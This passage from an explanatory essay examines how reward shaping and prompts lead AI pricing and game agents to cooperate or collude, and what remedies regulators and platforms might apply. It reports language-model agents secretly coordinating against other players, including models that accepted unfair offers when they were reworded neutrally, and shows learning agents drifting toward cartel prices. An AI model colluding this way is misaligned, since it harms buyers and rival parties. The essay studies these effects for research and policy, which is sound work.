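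Ten of twelve models accepted both kinds of help at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz had four of the smaller models keep playing with the tools. The partners coordinated against the others and created lasting gaps in the scores.

Accepting an offer of secret advice doesn't prove that an agent cares about its partner, because a self-interested agent would also want the advantage. The instructions to maximize survival and points explain part of the result for some models. Without them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 14% of the offers, down from 100%. But the eight models with publicly available weights behaved the same with or without those instructions.

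Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the two models that refused every openly unfair offer. Their reasons may have differed, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted help that was available to all players on equal terms and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused it. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the secret channel neutrally, without mentioning unfairness or the other players' potential losses, which were unchanged, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. Four newer models also accepted the neutrally worded offers.

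## Choosing whose payoffs enter an AI agent's reward

Developers can write a social preference into an AI agent's reward as well as its prompt. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward. Prosocial reward shaping adds a term for others' payoffs to that reward. Researchers developed the main versions for games without customers, which causes problems when someone uses them in a market.

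### Rewards that count the other agents

A simple version comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. With two agents, each one's reward becomes

(1 − k) × own reward + k × partner's reward.

Weighting the partner's payoff by k and the agent's own by 1 − k is equivalent to a constant rival weight of λ = k/(1 − k), so k = 0.5 gives a team reward. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, hunting together pays each player 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays −2. A self-interested agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. At k = 0.5, this threshold falls to 37.5%.

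Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a higher k for either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt, and that a high enough k for one player is sufficient. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A developer who cares only about its own agent's payoff could therefore want to make that agent prosocial, though Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this may backfire in games that aren't Stag Hunts.

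Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned Fehr and Schmidt's formula into a training reward. Agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single moment would make an agent that had just picked an apple look better off than the others. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total for each agent, in which older rewards count for less and less. The α and β penalties apply to the gaps between these totals, averaged over the other agents.

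"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" (Hughes et al., 2018) reports experiments with agents that dislike unequal rewards, in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only where enough others remain unpicked. Agents can also fine each other. A dislike of being ahead (β) worked better in Cleanup, because it immediately lowered the reward from free riding. A dislike of being behind (α) worked better in Harvest, where even one such agent in five helped by punishing those that overharvested.

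McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a target for how rewards should be divided. The actual division is an angle, the arctangent of the other agents' average reward divided by one's own, and the agent maximises

own reward − g × |target angle − actual angle|,

where g sets the cost of missing the target. At 0° the target is for the others to get nothing, at 45° it is for the agent to earn the same as the others' average, and at 90° it is for the others to get everything.

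In a variant of Harvest, groups earned 588 on average with a target of 0°, 666 with 45° and 1,553 with 90°. In Cleanup, the same targets yielded −10, 1 and 564, while a mixed population averaging 75° did best, with 1,939. McKee and colleagues chose g by testing populations with a 90° target, which could have favored high angles. Most of the gains in the all-altruist (90°) groups also went to a few agents.

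A later method with the same name, from *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), works differently. It uses the cosine and sine weights described earlier and applies the sine to the others' average reward. With two agents, this again gives a constant λ. With more agents, averaging splits the weight among the others. Ten sellers at 45° in the quantity market would give each rival a λ of only 1/9 and earn a margin of 2. If the reward used the sum of the others' profits instead, they would charge the monopoly price.

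Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with fairness. (A preprint appeared in July 2026, but the method dates from a 2022 conference.) For two agents their formula is

[s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s measures selfishness and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. They apply it to expected future rewards rather than past ones. When the two rewards are equal, a small change in either counts just as it would in an ordinary weighted average, whatever ρ is. Two identical sellers with s = 0.5 would therefore charge the monopoly price even if they met only once, and the fairness term would do nothing to stop them.

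All of these methods except the purely selfish baseline need other agents' rewards as an input. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same model to estimate how well the others are doing. In Cleanup and in a game where someone must pull a lever to let the others out of a room, these agents did as well as those that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more in total, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

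### A cartel can pass for cooperation

Cleanup and Harvest affect only their five agents, so a reward that counts all the agents counts total welfare. The pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used has two agents and represents buyers only by an equation that turns prices into sales (a demand curve). The buyers receive no reward, so none of these formulas gives them any weight, whatever values the developer chooses for k, α, β or the angle.

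Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest keeping k at or below 0.5, so that an agent sacrifices its own payoff only when doing so raises the total payoff. In a market, that total includes only the sellers' payoffs, so forming a cartel raises it.

Their theorem applies directly to a cartel. Suppose two sellers in the quantity market have a discount factor of 0.6 and choose between grim trigger and always producing 4. The table gives the value of each seller's profits over all rounds.

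| Rules | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use grim trigger | 45 | 45 |
| Seller 1 uses grim trigger, seller 2 always produces 4 | 39 | 44 |
| Both always produce 4 | 40 | 40 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which joining the cartel corresponds to hunting the stag. A self-interested seller joins only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to join. At k = 0.1 the threshold is 25%, and above k = 0.2 (a λ of 0.25) the seller joins whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival then learns that joining is profitable, even if its own reward is purely selfish. One prosocial agent can therefore be enough to bring about collusion, for the same reason that one helps hunters coordinate on the stag.

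Inequity aversion would make a price war easy to threaten, through the same envy that led agents to punish greedy harvesters. At α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, the highest one-shot margin in the quantity market is 4.14, barely above the 4 that self-interested sellers earn. The lowest is only 0.92, because a seller who hates being behind won't cut output alone. If sellers threaten to return to that outcome after a breach, the critical discount factor for full collusion falls from 0.53 to 0.13.

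McKee and colleagues' target angle does not determine the price. Two sellers who earn the same profit hit a 45° target exactly, whether they compete or share a monopoly. If missing the target by one radian (57°) reduces a seller's reward by 18, which is one seller's share of the monopoly profit for a round, any equal output from 3 to about 4.6 each is a one-shot equilibrium. Under Madhushani and colleagues' formula, sellers with the same 45° angle would want only the monopoly output. Knowing only that an agent has a social value orientation of 45° is therefore not enough to predict its price.

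Putting buyers into the simulation as agents, as Erlei and Meub did in their markets for expert services, solves only part of the problem. If the reward averages over a thousand buyers, the weight on each is again tiny and the seller behaves almost selfishly. To make the reward track total welfare, the developer has to add up everyone's payoffs, including the buyers'.

Mohamed and colleagues' method would make a weight on rivals easier to implement but would help little with a weight on consumers. Competing firms don't normally show each other their accounts, so a real agent could have trouble finding out its rival's profit. A pricing agent that had learned how prices and sales affect its own profit could estimate its rival's fairly well, particularly if their costs were similar. But the agent has never bought anything, so it has no experience from which to estimate what a purchase is worth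 to a buyer.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these rewards in a pricing game. In the closest study, Lu and colleagues gave language models preferences through worked examples rather than a reward. The results are hard to attribute to those preferences.

Calvano and colleagues' market would suit such an experiment, because anyone can calculate what each reward should lead to. If sellers put a weight of λ on the rival's profit and θ on consumer surplus, and each serves a share s of all potential buyers, their one-shot margin is

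(1 − θ)/(4[1 − (1 + λ)s]).

The share depends on the price, so the predictions in this table come from solving for both together. Each unit costs 1 to produce.

| Reward | λ | θ | Predicted one-shot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Some concern for the rival | 0.5 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Team reward | 1 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Some concern for consumers | 0 | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| Some concern for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
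| Total welfare | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Researchers would train many pairs of agents from scratch with each reward, using at least two learning methods, and record consumer surplus as well as profit. Half the pairs should have no memory of past prices. If memoryless agents with λ = 0.5 charge about 1.71, the preference explains the high price. If agents with memory charge more than that, the researchers should look for collusion by forcing one agent to cut its price.

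That test needs a correction because, as Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) point out in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, a seller making its best short-run response will also cut its price after a rival does. In their experiment, such responses accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment, counting only cases in which the rival could detect the cut. They subtract the short-run response and treat only the remainder as possible evidence of a threat. Adding concern for others to the reward also changes the short-run response, so researchers would need to recalculate it for each λ and θ.

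The results could differ from the table because learning often stops somewhere other than an equilibrium. For example, agents trained with a team reward might fail to find the monopoly price because neither can tell which of them caused a change in the total. The self-interested pairs would show how much of any difference comes from the training method rather than the preference.

### When only one seller changes its reward

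A company can choose its own agent's reward but usually not its competitor's. In the quantity market discussed earlier, if only one seller cares about its rival, that seller cuts its output and loses profit to the rival.

Concern for consumers has the opposite effect. With θ = 0.5, the lone adopter produces 7.2 and the rival cuts its output to 2.4. The adopter earns 17.28, more than it would by caring only about profit, and the rival earns 5.76. Consumer surplus rises from 32 to 46.08. The adopter would earn the most, 18, with θ = 1/3, and any positive θ below 0.6 would earn it more than self-interest.

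*Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* describes this commitment effect, which works only if the rival knows about the commitment and believes it. A company can commit by changing its charter or hiring a manager with known views. An AI agent with a published reward might serve the same purpose if the company couldn't secretly retrain it.

As before, the advantage disappears when both sellers do it. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the least developed countries and based its incentives on sales volume rather than profit. Medicines became much cheaper there, other drug companies copied the approach, and competition intensified.

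Concern for consumers can also keep competitors out. Suppose a monopolist in the quantity market faces a potential entrant that would have to spend 7 per round to operate. The entrant would earn 16 before that cost against a self-interested incumbent, so it would enter. If the incumbent has θ = 0.5, the entrant would earn at most about 6 before the cost, even with the θ most profitable for it, so it stays out. The incumbent then produces 8 alone, the same total as two self-interested firms, so buyers pay the ordinary duopoly price. It earns 32, twice what it would earn in that duopoly. In the paper's model, this kind of concern can lower consumer surplus in the long run because fewer firms stay in the market.

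These results all depend on sellers choosing quantities. Suppose instead that they set prices for differing goods, as in the price-setting market from the rival-weight calculations, and that each seller's sales are 6 minus its own margin plus half its rival's margin. Self-interested sellers again earn 16 each, and would earn 18 each in a cartel, but the gains from adoption are reversed.

| Who changes | Quantity-setting: adopter, rival | Price-setting: adopter, rival |
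|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| One seller adopts λ = 0.5 | 11.52, 23.04 | 16.01, 17.12 |
| One seller adopts θ = 0.5 | 17.28, 5.76 | 13.61, 13.34 |

A seller who cares about its rival raises its price, and the rival responds by raising its own, which makes up for the first seller's lost sales. The first seller's gain is tiny, only 0.07 even at λ = 0.25, but if both sellers adopt λ = 0.5, each earns 17.28. A seller who cares about consumers cuts its price, the rival follows, and both lose money.

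Pricing agents usually set prices, not quantities. So a company that chose its agent's reward purely for profit would, if anything, choose concern for rivals, and could accurately describe the agent as cooperative. It would choose concern for consumers only if it were required to, or if customers or owners valued the policy enough to make up for the lost profit.

### Measuring what buyers gain

A company that wants to include buyers has to estimate consumer surplus, which sales records don't show. In Calvano and colleagues' market, this surplus depends on how much buyers like each product as well as on prices. Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, note that an online platform may not have that information. When they replaced consumer surplus with a measure based only on the displayed sellers' prices, the platform still learned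 optimal rules.

That result is less reassuring for a seller's reward. Brero and colleagues' platform maximised only the substitute, so the substitute just had to rank outcomes correctly. A seller adds consumer surplus to its profit, so the size of the surplus estimate matters too. In the quantity market, two sellers who each intend a θ of 0.25 should charge a margin of 2.4. If they estimate surplus at twice its true value, θ is effectively 0.5 and they charge no margin. If they estimate it at half its true value, the margin is about 3.3. If an agent controls both price and quality, a measure based only on price also gives it a reason to cut quality along with price.

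A company can estimate how a small price change affects buyers without knowing the full demand curve. Raising a price by a cent costs buyers about a cent for each unit they buy. For larger changes, the company can multiply the price rise by the average of sales before and after, which is exact when demand is a straight line. In the running example, raising the margin from 4 to 6 cuts sales from 8 to 6, so buyers lose 2 × 7 = 14. In practice, sales also change with the season, the rival's price and other factors, so a company would need to vary its prices deliberately to isolate the effect of its own price.

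Several sellers may also count the same consumers. If each includes the whole market's surplus, even modest weights can together push prices below cost. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* discusses an alternative in which a firm counts only its own customers' surplus. In the quantity market, this raises the weight θ at which sellers price at cost from 0.5 to 0.67 with two sellers and from 0.1 to 0.18 with ten, so it reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The remedy described earlier, giving rivals' profits the same weight as consumer surplus, would require each company to know its competitors' profits.

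### Changing the market instead

A platform or regulator can leave agents self-interested but change what they do out of self-interest. Garra tested three such remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, using the profit and competitive prompts from the earlier language-model experiments.

The mildest measure was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second charged sellers for expected damages. A simulated regulator added up each seller's past overcharges and subtracted a share of the total from its profit. The share rose with the current market price. Nobody told the agents about the charge, so they saw only their lower profits. The third measure added a seller that set random prices around the one-shot duopoly price.

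| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, competitive prompt | One-shot benchmark | Profit-prompt runs above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, and expected damages removed most of it. Garra also reports that the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under either remedy. With only seven runs per condition, this is weak evidence that the difference disappeared, and it was still 0.13 under the warning. Garra calls the results exploratory, and they come from a single model.

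Expected damages resemble a consumer weight imposed from outside. Suppose each seller in the quantity market expects to pay back a quarter of its overcharge, which is the amount by which its margin exceeds the competitive margin of 4, multiplied by the units it sells. The cartel's preferred margin then falls from 6 to 5.33. If sellers expect to pay back half, it falls to 4, and they gain nothing by colluding. Unlike a large θ, damages never push sellers to price below cost, because the charge is zero at or below the competitive price.

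Garra's design borrows from a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines don't change a cartel's long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly, which is a large advantage over a real regulator. A real one would have to estimate that price from costs and demand, and would penalise ordinary competition if its estimate were too low.

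The random entrant had the largest effect, although it didn't undercut aggressively. Any third seller would have some of this effect, which is why the benchmark drops to 1.38, but the agents priced below even that. This is possibly because neither rewards nor threats could teach a seller that sets prices at random to keep them high. Garra notes that prices this low may reflect too much competitive pressure. Someone would also have to run the extra seller as a real business.

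Platforms that decide which sellers face each other could also change the pairings. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, agents rewarded only for their own profit either kept the same partner throughout or got a new one at random from time to time. Keeping the same partner raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between the one-shot and monopoly levels (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs, and in all 25 repetitions with a simpler learning program.

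The effect also appeared when agents could neither see their rival's prices nor exchange messages. An agent that can't observe a price cut can't punish it, so these high prices weren't collusion in the economic sense. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the prices of two agents that always learn from the same events can drift upward together, because when one tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it was charging. About half of the predictions they made to test this explanation were correct.

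The main agents had a language model attached, but a simple table of learned values set the price. In a separate test where language models set the prices, two sizes of Qwen2.5 showed the effect when they couldn't see the rival's price, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B priced high whether or not they kept their partners. Changing partners is also possible only where a platform assigns them, so it wouldn't work for two petrol stations on the same road.

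A platform can also build concern for consumers into its own rules. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, trained a simulated platform to decide which of two sellers to show to customers. The platform was rewarded for consumer surplus, while the sellers were Q-learning programs rewarded only for profit. The sellers' unit cost was either 1 or 1.5, and the platform wasn't told which. The platform received its reward for each rule it tried after the sellers had learned to price under that rule.

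| Display rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best rule from a random search | 0.464 |
| Show any seller charging 1.55 or less | 0.643 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 training runs | 0.697 |
| Hand-designed rule that rewards undercutting | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 training runs | 0.743 |

The learned rules beat the fixed price cap by 8.4% on average, but a simple human-designed rule did better than that average. Five of the 25 training runs went badly and lowered the average. The best learned rules reached 0.755.

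The hand-designed rule shows both sellers if both charge about 1.31 or less. Otherwise, it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they tie, and it never shows a seller charging more than 1.55. When the unit cost was 1, the sellers usually ended up at 1.31, well below the one-shot price of 1.47 without the rule. A seller who raised its price from there would be hidden, and one who cut it would lose more from the lower margin than it gained from extra sales.

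With this arrangement, only the platform counts consumer surplus, so sellers don't count the same buyers several times. It also works without access to the sellers' rewards. But a platform that earns commission on sales may not want to maximise consumer surplus. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also warn that such rules can reduce sellers' profits or shut some sellers out, and they haven't tested the rules on sellers that learn in other ways.

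The rule relies on sellers being selfish enough to undercut each other. Suppose both charge 1.55 and the unit cost is 1. Each earns 0.254, but a seller that drops to the next available price, 1.47, becomes the only one on display and earns 0.421. A self-interested seller would undercut. A seller that values its rival's profit more than about 66% as much as its own would not, because the rival would lose all its profit. If a developer had trained both agents with a team reward to make them cooperative, they could stay at 1.55, and consumer surplus would be 0.64 instead of the 0.87 it would be at 1.31.
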